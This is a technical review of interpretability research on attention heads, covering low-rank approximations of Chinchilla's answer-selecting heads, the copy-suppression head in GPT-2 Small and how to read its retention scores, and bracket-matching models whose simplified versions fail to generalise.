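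They next ran a singular value decomposition on the pooled deviations of the queries and keys. The top three directions captured roughly 65–80% of the variance, depending on the head. They decomposed the values separately, without subtracting the average, and the top three directions captured 80–90%. For every head, the gain from adding more directions fell off after the third, so they kept three. Three random directions out of 128 would capture about 2% of the variance on average.

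The substitute is therefore a principal-components approximation, which keeps the averages and the part of each deviation along the three directions, and drops the rest. The averages may account for some of the heads' behaviour. Because the heads attend almost only to labels, Lieberum and colleagues suggested that the average query matches any label, in which case the three directions would only select among the four labels.

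One test reduced the heads' queries, keys and values to three dimensions each, then measured the heads' direct effect at the final token. This effect was not substantially different from that of the full heads.

The other test measured the total effect. Take a recipient prompt whose right answer is A and a donor prompt whose right answer is C. The procedure had four steps:

1. Run the donor prompt and record each correct letter head's query at the final token and its keys at the four labels.
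2. Reduce these queries and keys to three dimensions.
3. Run the recipient prompt with the reduced queries and keys in place of its own, and compute the attention pattern that results.
4. Use this pattern at the final token only, leave the values and the attention at every other position alone, and measure the loss on C, the donor's answer.

They restricted the replacement to these positions because they had built the approximation from them and had no reason to expect it to hold elsewhere. Repeating the procedure with the donor's full 128-dimensional queries and keys had the same effect. Both versions did worse than swapping all 45 components, because they changed only the correct letter heads.

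Lieberum and colleagues report this result in a chart of losses and in words, not as a retained percentage. If the full-rank swap counts as 100%, head-effect retention would be close to 100%, although the three directions hold only 65–80% of the variance. The discarded variance evidently matters little for choosing among A, B, C and D.

If a head's keys took only four values, one per label, their deviations from the average would span at most three dimensions, whatever feature distinguished them, so the number three is less surprising than it looks. In head 62 of layer 40, the keys form four tight clusters arranged as a tetrahedron, and the queries for each right answer point towards the matching cluster. A head that recognised the letter "B" and a head that recognised the second item in a list could both produce this pattern, because the second item in these prompts is always B.

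### What the three dimensions represent

Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the subspace encodes "Nth item in an enumeration". If so, the three directions found with A, B, C and D should still work when the labels or the formatting change. To test this, they repeated the swap on altered prompts. They left the values at full rank because values built from A to D could hardly produce other labels.

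Replacing the line breaks with full stops or semicolons made no significant difference, and neither did removing the introductory sentence. Position in the text is also an unlikely explanation, because the donor and recipient prompts differed in length and their labels were at different positions.

But when the labels were random capital letters, such as O, E, B and P, the low-rank attention did clearly worse than the full-rank attention and recovered only a third to a half of the loss. Some of the 125 discarded directions must therefore help the heads when the labels are unfamiliar. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did the task poorly even when intact, and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing, so that test provides little evidence about the subspace.

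With new labels, the queries and keys pointed in roughly the same directions as before, but their deviations were shorter. This suggests that the account fails because shorter deviations reduce the right label's advantage in score. For example, if the right label's score is 4 higher than each of the other three, it gets 95% of the attention among the four. Halving both the query and key deviations reduces the advantage to 1 and the share to 48%.

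On questions labelled A to D, three dimensions are enough for these heads to choose the right label, whatever those dimensions represent. They only partly represent "Nth item", because if they represented order alone, they would work equally well with random letters as labels. A related problem occurs in small bracket-matching models, where low-rank substitutes fail on new inputs.

A mixed feature is plausible given how models are trained. In the discussion under Nanda's post of *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, one reply points out that if the second choice is always labelled B in the training data, training does not push the model to distinguish "look for B" from "look for the second choice". Another suggests that a model may use both the label and the position, along with cues such as how many wrong answers came before.

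### Later work on answer-selecting heads

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) also traced the choice of answer symbol to attention in a few middle layers, and found that a sparse set of heads raises that symbol's probability in later layers. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) separated each option's position from its letter by shuffling the letters while leaving the options in place. Linear classifiers trained on the residual streams of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B could predict the winning option's position just after the last option, but could predict its new letter only near the point where the model answers.

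Llama and Qwen represented the labels differently. In Llama, the main directions of variation mostly followed the order of the list even after shuffling, but in Qwen they changed substantially, which suggests that Qwen mixes position with alphabetical order. "Nth item" may therefore describe one model better than another.

Wong and colleagues also found that replacing a low-rank part of an activation can recover more of an effect than replacing all of it. They moved the right answer's text to another label, then restored activations from the original prompt at the line breaks after the options, matching them by label. In Llama, restoring a single direction recovered 75% of the effect on the original answer's logit, while restoring the whole vector recovered 18%. The whole vector also brings in content that conflicts with the surrounding text. In Qwen, the single direction recovered 38% and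 the whole vector 91%. These tests changed the residual stream, not individual heads.

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic broke Claude 3.5 Haiku's attention scores into contributions from pairs of features, which are directions in the residual stream that the researchers could interpret. For a question about the year the Second World War ended, the relevant heads matched query features for an upcoming multiple-choice answer with "correct answer" features on the option's tokens. Here the keys do mark correctness. This is possible because the heads attend to the option's text and not only to the label before it.

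*Correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* argues that this cannot be the whole mechanism. If the options come before the question, no token in an option can reflect whether that option is right. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct still scored 91.8% on school science questions in that order, compared with 98.6% in the usual order, and nearly the same heads had the largest direct effects in both. The post acknowledges that this evidence is limited, because the same heads could act at the end even if earlier layers found the answer differently.

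Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, returned to an answer-selection head in Haiku and studied its behaviour on ordinary text. None of its strongest activating examples was a multiple-choice question. The head was also active when the model classified sentiment or followed a dialogue between two speakers. In the cases they examined, the QK circuit matched a query for relevant content to content the model had marked as relevant, and the OV circuit copied content from the attended token. They did not measure how much of the head's activity comes from multiple-choice questions, but such questions make up only a small part of the data.

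The features differed between contexts. The head's key weights brought together features for "relevant content" that were nearly orthogonal in the residual stream. A principal component analysis of the head's activations showed one continuous cloud, whereas another head in the study split cleanly into three behaviours. Luger and colleagues guessed that the answer-selection head performs one general function, possibly of irreducibly high rank, but they had no description precise enough to test.

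A high-rank head can look three-dimensional when it is tested only on four-option questions. Lieberum and colleagues saw the same heads at work on a synthetic multiple-choice task, but did not test them on general text. Their compression therefore shows how many dimensions the heads need to tell four labels apart, which could be far fewer than their other functions require.

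## The copy-suppression head in GPT-2 Small and what "76.9% explained" means

Ordinary text is a harder test for an account of a head than prompts of a single kind. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) tested their account of head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small (L10H7) on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of the web pages OpenAI used to train the model. They proposed that the head has one main function across this text and built a substitute that performs only that function. By their measure, the substitute retains 76.9% of the head's effect.

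McDougall and colleagues describe what L10H7 does, which they call copy suppression, in three steps. Suppose the model has read "All's fair in love and". Components in earlier layers raise the logit of "love", which is already in the text. L10H7 then attends from "and" back to "love". Finally, it writes against the unembedding direction of "love", which lowers that word's logit and makes the right continuation, "war", more probable. In another example, the text mentions Adobe users who picked easy-to-guess passwords, and the head lowers the logit of a second "Adobe" where the next word is "passwords".

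Copy suppression also explains two earlier findings. Wang and colleagues had found that some heads, including L10H7, lower the logit of the correct name in indirect object identification. That name is already in the sentence and earlier heads predict it, so a copy-suppressing head lowers its logit, though not by enough to change the model's answer. Olsson and colleagues had described heads that attend like induction heads but lower the logit of the token they attend to instead of raising it. L10H7 scores higher on both behaviours than any other head in GPT-2 Small. A researcher who studied only one of the two tasks could easily have concluded that the head was specific to that task.

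As a first check on web text, McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head improves most, which account for half of its total benefit. They counted a case as copy suppression if a token from the text was among the model's ten most likely predictions just before the head acts, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten tokens whose logits it lowered most. Eighty percent of the sampled cases qualified. The sample contains only predictions where the head helped a lot, so the figure doesn't describe what the head does on typical text.

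### What the weights show

The weights allow a check on every token in the vocabulary. Let $u_s$ be the unembedding direction of token $s$, and let $e_t$ be the vector that represents token $t$ when the head reads it. For $e_t$, McDougall and colleagues used the output of the model's first MLP layer, since later components rely on it more than on the original embedding. Deleting the original embedding after that layer even lowered the model's loss slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. They then computed two tables, each with a row and a column for all 50,257 tokens:

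$$O_{st} = e_t\, W_{OV}\, u_s^{\top}, \qquad A_{st} = u_s\, W_{QK}\, e_t^{\top}.$$

The first table gives the change in the logit of $s$ when the head attends to $t$. If the head suppresses whatever it attends to, the diagonal entries $O_{tt}$ should be among the most negative in their columns. For 84.70% of tokens, the diagonal entry is one of the ten most negative in its column, and for 98.86% it is in the most negative 5%. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of", "the" and "in", which a writer may repeat at any time. On real text, when the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten it suppressed most in 78.24% of cases.

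This table has about 2.5 billion entries but, like the OV matrix, a rank of at most 64. The head therefore cannot lower each token's logit independently, and some of the suppression must fall on other tokens. In 42% of the cases on real text, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but was not the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was a variant of the same word, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". The variants have similar embeddings, but McDougall and colleagues thought the similarity was too weak to explain the whole pattern. They suggested that the head suppresses a word together with related words.

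The second table gives the attention score of token $t$ when the residual stream contains a prediction of $s$. The diagonal entry is the largest in its row for 95.72% of tokens, so the head attends most to the token that the model is about to predict. However, GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so the head might just match similar vectors, whatever their source. To test this, McDougall and colleagues repeated the calculation with $e_s$ in place of $u_s$, as if $s$ were the current token and not the predicted one. The diagonal entries ranked much lower, which counts against simple matching.

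Both calculations give the head one pure token at a time. By layer 10 the residual stream also contains information about context, position and much else, so the calculations show only what the head would do with idealised inputs. Finding out whether it does this on real text, and whether it does much besides, requires intervening on the running model.

### An ablation that keeps only copy suppression

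The head's output at position $i$ is a sum of one vector for each token $j$ that it can attend to:

$$r_{ij} = a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}.$$

McDougall and colleagues replaced this output with a substitute built as follows:

1. Run the model normally and record the vectors $r_{ij}$, which include the head's real attention weights.
2. Multiply the residual stream at position $i$ by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens the model is predicting at that stage. Researchers call this the logit lens.
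3. Rank the tokens in the text by how probable this prediction makes them, and keep the top 5%. Replace the vectors from all the others with averages.
4. For each token kept, reduce $r_{ij}$ to its component along that token's own unembedding direction, and keep this component only if it is negative.
5. Use the sum of what remains in place of the head's direct contribution to the final logits.

If $\hat u_j$ is the unembedding direction of token $j$ scaled to length one, the fourth step keeps

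$$\min(0,\; r_{ij} \cdot \hat u_j)\, \hat u_j.$$

In the example, the model is predicting "love" at the word "and", so "love" passes the filter. The ablation reduces its vector to one negative number, the amount by which the head lowers the logit of "love". In a text of 200 tokens, ten tokens would pass the filter at each position.

The substitute is rank one for each source token, but it is not a low-rank matrix over the vocabulary, because each token has its own direction. Together, these directions extend beyond the 64 dimensions in which the head can write. The substitute restricts what the head can write given what it reads, so when the head reads "love", it may only lower the logit for "love". Lieberum and colleagues did the reverse with Chinchilla's multiple-choice heads. They fixed three directions for all prompts and then tried to interpret them. The copy-suppression account specifies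 its directions in advance, without fitting them to the data, so this ablation tests the account directly.

The effect to be explained is small. In the published version, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024), *Copy Suppression*, removing the head's direct effect on the logits raises the model's loss by 0.0102, and removing its effect through later components raises it by 0.0016. The intact loss is about 3.03, so a substitute that did nothing would still leave the loss within 0.4% of normal, and whole-model retention would be useless here. They used head-effect retention in its KL form instead, $1 - \overline{D}_{\text{sub}}/\overline{D}_{\text{ref}}$, with the divergences averaged over the text. For a single prediction, with $\pi$ the intact model's distribution and $\tilde\pi$ the altered one, the divergence is

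$$D = \sum_t \pi(t) \log \frac{\pi(t)}{\tilde\pi(t)}.$$

The reference ablation replaces the head's direct effect with its average. The table gives the main scores together with those from the appendices.

| What the test keeps of L10H7 | Measure | Effect retained |
|---|---|---|
| Each token's own direction, negative part only | KL divergence | 81.1% |
| The top 5% of predicted source tokens | KL divergence | 95.2% |
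| Both restrictions together | KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Both, on the 1% of predictions that the head affects most | KL divergence | 88.1% |
| Both restrictions together | Net change in loss | 82% |
| Both restrictions together | Absolute change in loss | 45% |
| Attention recomputed from the unembedding direction alone | KL divergence | 25% |
| The same, with related words grouped and fitted scaling | KL divergence | 61% |

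Restricting the output alone lowers the score by 18.9 percentage points, and restricting the source tokens alone lowers it by 4.8. If these losses added, the combined score would be 76.3%, close to the actual 76.9%. Most of what the substitute fails to capture is therefore in the head's output. This may well include the suppression of related words, since the substitute keeps only the exact token's direction.

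### How much the score supports the account

The 76.9% score is based on KL divergence, which for small changes grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits. This makes the score higher than one based on the size of the changes themselves, so it does not mean that the substitute reproduces 76.9% of each change the head makes to the logits. For example, a substitute that always moved the logits in the same direction as the head but only 52% as far would leave an error of 48% of the head's effect. The square of 0.48 is 0.23, so it would score 77%. The real substitute's errors are surely less uniform than this.

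McDougall and colleagues also sorted the predictions into 100 equal groups by how much the reference ablation affected them. The substitute retained 88.1% in the most affected group, so the account works best where the head matters most. The overall score, which weights each prediction by the size of the head's effect on it, is 76.9%, so the other 99 groups together must score less than that.

The net loss measure averages the change in loss over all predictions, so increases and decreases can cancel. The absolute loss measure ignores the sign of each change. Suppose that removing the head changes the loss by +0.05 on one token and −0.03 on another, while using the substitute changes it by +0.02 and −0.02. The substitute's net change is zero, so retention is 100% by the net measure. Its absolute changes total 0.04, half the 0.08 from removing the head, so retention is 50% by the absolute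 measure.

Such cancellation is common with L10H7 because the head worsens predictions almost as often as it improves them. The 82% on net loss supports the claim that copy suppression accounts for most of the head's average benefit to the model. The 45% on absolute loss shows that this account is much worse at reproducing the head's effect on individual predictions. The substitute did better on this measure in the 1% of cases with the most extreme changes in loss, but it still retained only 73.3%.

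McDougall and colleagues give one reason why the loss results look worse than the KL divergence results. Changing the logit of a very improbable correct token alters the loss but hardly affects the KL divergence. The substitute discards many such changes because it keeps only tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. Scale probably explains part of the gap too, because absolute loss is not squared. The imaginary substitute that moved the logits 52% as far would score about 52% on absolute loss, not 77%.

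The comparison with other heads weakens the claim more. McDougall and colleagues applied the same ablation to every head in layers 9 to 11. If the score measures copy suppression, heads that don't suppress copying should score low. L10H7 did score highest, but many other heads retained more than 50%. One version of this comparison kept both the positive and the negative components. In that version, a head that copies can be expected to score high, since it writes along the same directions with the opposite sign. But the overall pattern suggests that a head can score fairly high on this test whatever its function.

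This is probably because KL divergence gives most weight to tokens that the model predicts with high probability, and the filter keeps source tokens that the model predicts with high probability. The filter can therefore retain much of the measured effect of a head that does not specifically act on predicted words. If an unrelated head would score 50%, L10H7's 76.9% recovers a little over half of the remaining 50 points, but the 50% is only an illustration, not an established baseline. A control on L10H7 itself would help, for example one that projected each vector onto the unembedding direction of some other token in the text.

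McDougall and colleagues' central claim is that at least 76.9% of the head's role is copy suppression. The head also suppresses related words, and a substitute that kept this behaviour would presumably score higher, which gives some support to "at least". But the other heads' scores suggest that the procedure itself may account for some of the 76.9%. It is safer to treat the number as the result of one particular test than as a lower bound on how much of the head they have explained.

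### How the head detects a prediction

The substitute that restricts source tokens uses the head's real attention weights and only discards some of the tokens that receive them. Its 95.2% score therefore shows that the attention that matters falls on words the model is predicting, but not how the head's QK circuit finds those words.

According to the account, the head detects a prediction of "love" from the unembedding direction of "love" in the residual stream. To test this, McDougall and colleagues recomputed each token's attention score using only the component of the stream along that token's unembedding direction. The head retained only 25% of its effect. Its output was left unrestricted, so the 25% is comparable with the 95.2%, not the 76.9%.

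The worst failures often involved proper nouns and similar words. The intact head attended most to a capitalised word nine times as often as the restricted head did. McDougall and colleagues therefore let the query use the unembedding directions of all related tokens, such as plurals and forms with different capitalisation, and fitted a scaling factor and a constant for every token in the vocabulary. Retention rose to 61% on text they had not used for fitting.

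That is a large improvement, but it required fitting about 100,000 numbers, two for each token. They describe how readily the head suppresses each word but don't explain why. The 61% is therefore the score of a looser account, in which the head responds to a family of related directions with a strength that varies by word.

McDougall and colleagues looked at the 57 cases out of 6,000 in which the improved version still differed most from the intact model. In 39 of them, the head attended most to a capitalised word. They concluded that the restricted query missed cases where the head should suppress a word, and that the head was not performing some other task. This is plausible, but they inspected only the largest failures, and the many smaller ones could have other causes.

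Other tests located some of the missing information. One test took the predictions that the head improves most and rebuilt the keys of the two tokens it attended to most, using token identity alone. The attention weight on these tokens averaged 0.21, and the change lowered it by a median of 0.09, so the keys also depend on the surrounding text. On the query side, a component perpendicular to the unembedding direction also guides the head's attention. The tests did not establish what this component represents, but in indirect object identification, the heads that write the predicted name into the residual stream also write this component.

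The unembedding direction still has a causal effect. When McDougall and colleagues added more of the right name's direction to the head's query, the head's attention to that name increased. The head therefore uses this direction as one of its signals, but restricting the query to it removes most of the head's effect. The evidence for what the head does is much stronger than the evidence for what determines when it acts. McDougall and colleagues say that they cannot explain exactly when or how strongly the head will suppress a word.

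### Other models and an outside assessment

McDougall and colleagues repeated the attention-table analysis on every head in GPT-2 Medium. The two heads with the clearest pattern were among the three that most suppressed the correct name in the indirect object identification task. The researchers also found weaker examples in Pythia, a family of open models that, unlike GPT-2, use separate embedding and unembedding matrices.

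In the published version, McDougall and colleagues added Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to their analysis. These models also have copy-suppressing heads, but each head has a much smaller effect, possibly because larger models spread the function over more heads. Some of these heads suppress copying on web text but not on repeated random tokens. On indirect object identification, the Llama models had no clear division between heads that promote the right name and heads that suppress it. The 76.9% figure applies to one head in GPT-2 Small, and the work on larger models shows only that similar behaviour occurs there.

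Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* offers an outside judgement. Mechanistic Validity is a project that grades claims about the internals of models, in this case against 27 criteria. It rates copy suppression "Causally suggestive, approaching Mechanistically supported". Several of the grades behind this verdict don't match the study:

- The case study lists the evidence as coming from GPT-2 Small only, which overlooks GPT-2 Medium, Pythia and Llama-2.
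- It records no test of whether a stronger signal produces a stronger response. McDougall and colleagues did run one, on the head's attention, when they increased the right name's direction in its query.
- It grades the evidence for sufficiency as partial without discussing the preserving ablation, which is the study's main test of sufficiency.
- It gives high marks for specificity, on the grounds that removing these heads makes the model repeat words wrongly and does little other damage. The study contains examples of such errors but does not measure how often they occur.

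The last point matters most, because the case study calls this specificity result unusually clean and bases much of its verdict on it. Some of the case study's criticisms are fair. It notes that no one has established when the head suppresses a word and when it lets the model repeat it, and that suppression could be a side effect of a more general function, such as correcting predictions. McDougall and colleagues' results support that possibility, since they found that GPT-2 Small is slightly overconfident on average and that removing L10H7's direct effect makes it underconfident.

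### A suppressing head during training

It is unclear why a model would develop such a head. McDougall and colleagues considered that it might reduce overconfidence, correct earlier heads that copy too readily, or offset a side effect of using one matrix for embedding and unembedding. They proposed testing the second idea by checking whether copy-suppression heads form at the same time as copying heads.

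In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied the order in which copying and suppression develop by testing training checkpoints of Pythia models with 160M, 410M and 1B parameters on indirect object identification. Early in training, each model goes through a period of preferring the repeated name to the correct one. At its low point, the 160M model chose the correct name only 31.7% of the time, with an average logit difference of −0.753 between the correct and repeated names. By the end of training, that difference had risen to 3.790.

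To find a suppressing head in each fully trained model, they replaced the output of one head at a time with its average over the prompts and token positions of each sentence template. They selected the head whose replacement lowered the logit difference most.

| Model | Selected head | Intact logit difference | With the head replaced | Share kept | Accuracy with the head replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
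| 160M | L8H9 | 3.790 | 1.131 | 30% | 77.7% |
| 410M | L12H12 | 3.093 | 1.337 | 43% | 90.0% |
| 1B | L11H0 | 3.226 | 1.634 | 51% | 99.3% |

The choice of measure greatly affects these results. Accuracy depends only on which name scores higher, so the logit difference can shrink a lot before the answer changes. At 1B, replacing the head halves the logit difference, yet the model still chooses the right name 99.3% of the time. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the head hardly matters. The drops in the logit difference are probably somewhat inflated, though, because Dahiya and Blondin chose each head for having the largest drop, as they point out.

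These experiments replace the whole head, so they test whether it is necessary, not whether copy suppression describes what it does. The selected heads attend to the second mention of the repeated name and write against its unembedding direction. In the 160M model, 93% of the head's attention from the final token goes to that mention. But these heads lower the logit of the wrong answer, whereas L10H7 lowers that of the right answer on the same task. L10H7 attends to the name the model is about to predict, which in a trained model is the right one. The Pythia heads attend to the repeated name even though the trained model no longer favours it, so the three-step account does not obviously apply to them.

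Dahiya and Blondin then traced each selected head back through training. At the 160M model's low point, after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, its selected head gave less than 1% of its attention to the second mention. A thousand steps later it gave 85%, and the model was beginning to recover. Other heads were already copying the repeated name at the low point. Replacing 21 of them with averages from prompts in which no name repeats raised the logit difference by 0.804.

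They also tested whether the suppressing head is sufficient for the recovery by copying its fully trained weights into the model at its low point and leaving everything else unchanged. In the 160M model, the logit difference rose from −0.753 to 0.849, which is 35.3% of the distance to its final value. The same operation covered 67.9% of the distance at 410M and 40.5% at 1B. Copying eight randomly chosen heads covered between −4.7% and 10.7%. Multiplying the untrained head's output by 16 raised accuracy in the 160M model only to 36.3%, so the head at the low point is not a weak version of what it later becomes.

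In these models, harmful copying comes first and suppression develops later. We would expect this order if suppressing heads form to correct earlier copying, but the order alone doesn't establish that they do. Dahiya and Blondin suggest changing how copying develops during training and measuring whether suppression changes with it.

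## Bracket-matching models whose low-rank substitutes fail on new inputs

The three directions that Lieberum and colleagues found in Chinchilla's multiple-choice heads partly failed when random letters replaced the labels A to D. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, looked for similar failures in small models they trained themselves, so they knew which inputs were new. They reduced a head's queries and keys to a few directions, then compared the simplified model with the original on familiar and unfamiliar data.

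### Matching brackets by depth

The main task uses Dyck languages, which consist of strings of correctly balanced brackets, such as "([])[]" but not "([)]". After "[]([]", the only closing bracket that can come next is ")", because "(" is the most recently opened bracket that is still open. To predict it, a model has to find that open bracket, however far back it is, and identify its type.

One way to find the opening bracket that must be closed next is to use depth, the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. In "[]([]" the depths are 1, 0, 1, 2, 1. The current depth is 1, and the latest opening bracket at that depth is the "(" in third place, so that is the one to close. A transformer can follow this rule with two layers. The first computes the depth at every position, and the second attends to the latest opening bracket at the current depth.

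Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers, with one head per layer, on 200,000 sentences with 20 types of bracket, nested at most 10 deep. The queries and keys had 32 dimensions. The trained models seemed to use roughly the rule above. In the second head, the direction of a query or key mostly encoded depth and its length encoded position. Later brackets had longer keys, which would favour the most recent match.

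The researchers scored the model only on closing brackets at least ten positions after their matching opening brackets, and counted the closing bracket to which it gave the highest probability as its answer. Each of the four test sets had 20,000 sentences. They defined a sentence's structure as its pattern of opening and closing brackets, regardless of type, so "([])[]" and "[()]{}" have the same structure. The familiar set contained new sentences with structures from the training data. Two other sets had new structures, one with sentences of up to 32 tokens and one with longer sentences. The last set had deeper nesting, up to 20 levels.

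### Putting simplified attention back into the model

Friedman and colleagues simplified the second head, which matches brackets. Much as Lieberum and colleagues had done, they pooled the queries and keys from 1,000 training sentences, ran a singular value decomposition and used only the top few directions to compute the attention scores. They left the rest of the model unchanged.

A clustering version sorts the recorded queries and keys into groups and replaces each new vector with the nearest group's centre. A third substitute, called one-hot attention, uses no data. It keeps the original scores but gives all the attention to the highest-scoring token.

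They scored each substitute in two ways. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares its attention pattern $\tilde a$ with the original pattern $a$. It averages the KL divergence of each from their midpoint $m = (a + \tilde a)/2$:

$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2} D(a \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(\tilde a \,\|\, m).$$

The other score is the share of cases in which the simplified and original models make the same final prediction. It measures agreement with the original model rather than accuracy, so a substitute that corrects the original's mistakes scores lower. It also has no reference ablation to define 0%, so it doesn't measure head-effect retention.

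| Test sentences | Original model's accuracy | Substitutes from SVD or clustering | One-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar structures | 100% | Close to the original; nearly 100% agreement with only four directions | Close to the original |
| New structures, up to 32 tokens | Almost 100% | Considerably less agreement | Close to the original |
| New structures, longer | Almost 100% | Considerably less agreement | Close to the original |
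| Deeper nesting | About 75% | Less agreement; with eight directions, failures at depths 11 and 12, where the original still does well | Less agreement, but slightly higher accuracy than the original |

Friedman and colleagues plot the agreement on held-out data at each rank without stating percentages, but the direction of the gap is consistent. A researcher who tested the four-dimensional substitute only on familiar structures would have called it almost perfect, and would then have wrongly predicted that the model does badly on new structures, where it makes almost no errors.

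Sixteen pairs of brackets can balance in more than 35 million ways, even before their types are chosen, so almost any new sentence of ordinary length has a structure that was not in the model's training data. When Friedman and colleagues drew new sentences from the training distribution, the results were nearly identical to those for long sentences with new structures. The substitute therefore fails on ordinary data from the distribution they used to fit it. It succeeds on the familiar set, which is unusual because its longest sentence has only 30 tokens. Length probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the substitute also does worse on new structures of up to 32 tokens.

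### Why the missing directions matter later

On new structures, the low-rank substitute usually attends to a position too early in the sentence, at an even distance from the right one. A bracket and the point at which it needs closing always have depths of the same parity (both odd or both even). Parity is a prominent feature of the queries and keys, with odd and even depths on opposite sides of the third singular direction. The errors suggest that the substitute still separates odd depths from even ones but blurs the differences between depths of the same parity.

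A made-up two-dimensional head shows how this could go unnoticed. The first component of each key is −3 at odd depths and 3 at even depths. The second is −1 at depths 1 and 2, and 1 at depths 3 and 4. A query has the same components as the key it should match. If sentences never go beyond depth 2, the second component never varies, and the first accounts for 90% of the squared length of the keys. For a query at depth 2, the matching bracket scores 10 and a bracket at depth 1 scores −8. Deleting the second component changes these scores to 9 and −9, so the head still attends almost entirely to the matching bracket.

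Now let the nesting reach depth 4, with one opening bracket at each depth and a query looking for depth 4:

| Depth of the opening bracket | Key | Score with both components | Score with the first only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−3, −1) | −10 | −9 |
| 2 | (3, −1) | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | (−3, 1) | −8 | −9 |
| 4 | (3, 1) | 10 | 9 |

The intact head gives 88% of its attention to depth 4 and 12% to depth 2, while the substitute divides its attention equally between them. The first component still accounts for 90% of the squared length of the keys, so the failure can't be detected from that figure. The deleted component was unnecessary in shallow sentences because the depths differed in parity, but in deeper sentences it is the only component that distinguishes depth 4 from depth 2.

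The same example suggests why one-hot attention could beat the original. The intact head gives the right bracket the most attention, but gives some to a rival. If there were five rivals scoring 8 instead of just one, the right bracket would get only 60% of the attention. One-hot attention gives it all of the attention. In the real models, one-hot attention helped most at greater depths and where the original head already attended to the right place. A substitute can therefore make a model look better or worse at handling new inputs than it is.

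The reason the real head's fine distinctions fall outside the top directions is less certain. Friedman and colleagues noticed that the keys and queries for unfamiliar depths were less separated in the top directions, and suggested that the model may use additional directions for them. If so, fitting the decomposition on deeper sentences should help. But truncation can also remove a feature that is present in the fitting data if the feature carries too little variance.

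*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network without attention that learned to report two features of its input, one simple and one complex, and got both right on every held-out example. In the layer just before the output, the simple feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the complex one for about 5%, although the network used both in the same way. The top principal components separated inputs by the simple feature and showed almost nothing of the complex one. The difference narrowed when the network was trained on the complex feature first, so a feature's variance partly reflects when the network learned it. An earlier paper on these experiments, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), points out that any method that minimises squared error in reconstructing a model's internal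 vectors will favour high-variance features in the same way.

### Computer code and simple commands

Friedman and colleagues repeated the test on a less artificial task, predicting the next character of code. They trained models with four layers of four heads each on Java functions, then simplified the queries and keys of one head at a time. They counted only characters that the original model predicted correctly.

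Friedman and colleagues found higher agreement on new Java functions than on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go at every rank they tested. The difference was statistically significant, though it is based on three trained models. Java functions with deeper nesting showed no visible gap. They suggest that in code written by people, the surrounding text often indicates which bracket comes next, so the model depends less on exact matching.

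The gap also depended on what the model had to predict. It was small for spaces and Java keywords, and larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function. One head, whose attention pattern resembled that of an induction head, stood out on repeated names. With 16 of its 64 dimensions kept, the model agreed with the original on 75% of the characters in these names in Java and on as few as 61% in the other languages. This result is weaker evidence of an illusion than the bracket result, because the substitute already changed a quarter of these predictions on familiar data, where the failure would have been noticed.

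A further test used SCAN, a set of artificial instructions such as "turn thrice", which the model must translate into "TURN TURN TURN". When the new inputs used a known verb, "jump", in unfamiliar combinations, the test showed no discernible gap between the model and its low-rank substitute. Earlier work had found that models which succeed at this represent "jump" much like other verbs, so directions fitted to those verbs should work for "jump" too. Longer instructions produced a small but consistent gap.

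### What the failures refute

High agreement on one set of inputs does not guarantee that a substitute, or the account behind it, holds for other inputs. The bracket result establishes this by counterexample. The experiments used tiny models, so they don't show how often the problem occurs in large language models. Friedman and colleagues also simplified only one head at a time, and they note that simplifying a whole circuit might have larger effects.

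The low-rank descriptions still captured some of the head's behaviour. Plots of the top few directions showed that the second head organises its queries and keys by depth, position and parity. The eight-dimensional substitute reproduced many of the original's errors at familiar depths, where both models tended to attend two levels too high or too low. The plots also suggested a rule, that the head finds the latest open bracket at the current depth. This rule describes the model better than the substitute does, because it does not depend on structure and so correctly implies that the model will handle new structures. The mistake was to assume that the directions with the most variance contain everything the rule needs.

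Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues' companion paper, *Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models*, compared bracket models of the same size trained from different random starting points. Among wider models, the second head's queries and keys were more alike, but predictions on held-out data were less alike. The second MLP layer's output tracked the differences in prediction better than the queries and keys did. Even a perfect account of where this head attends might therefore not predict what the model does with a new sentence.

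### Predicting behaviour on unseen data

An interpretation can be judged by whether it predicts what a model does on new inputs, if agreement on familiar data is not enough. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested this on 270 small transformers that label strings of round brackets as valid or invalid.

The training strings were chosen so that a model could classify them perfectly by checking either that the brackets were properly nested or merely that there were as many closing brackets as opening ones. Every valid string passed both checks and every invalid one failed both. The new strings, such as "())(", had equal numbers but improper nesting. All the models reached at least 99% on familiar data, but on the new strings some followed the nesting rule, some followed the counting rule, and some used only the first bracket.

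Li and colleagues tried to predict how each model would classify new strings from its attention on familiar ones. They looked for heads whose attention, at the end of the string, distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from other positions. Only a model that checks nesting should need this distinction. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the new strings. Only 68% of the models that rejected most of the new strings had such a head.

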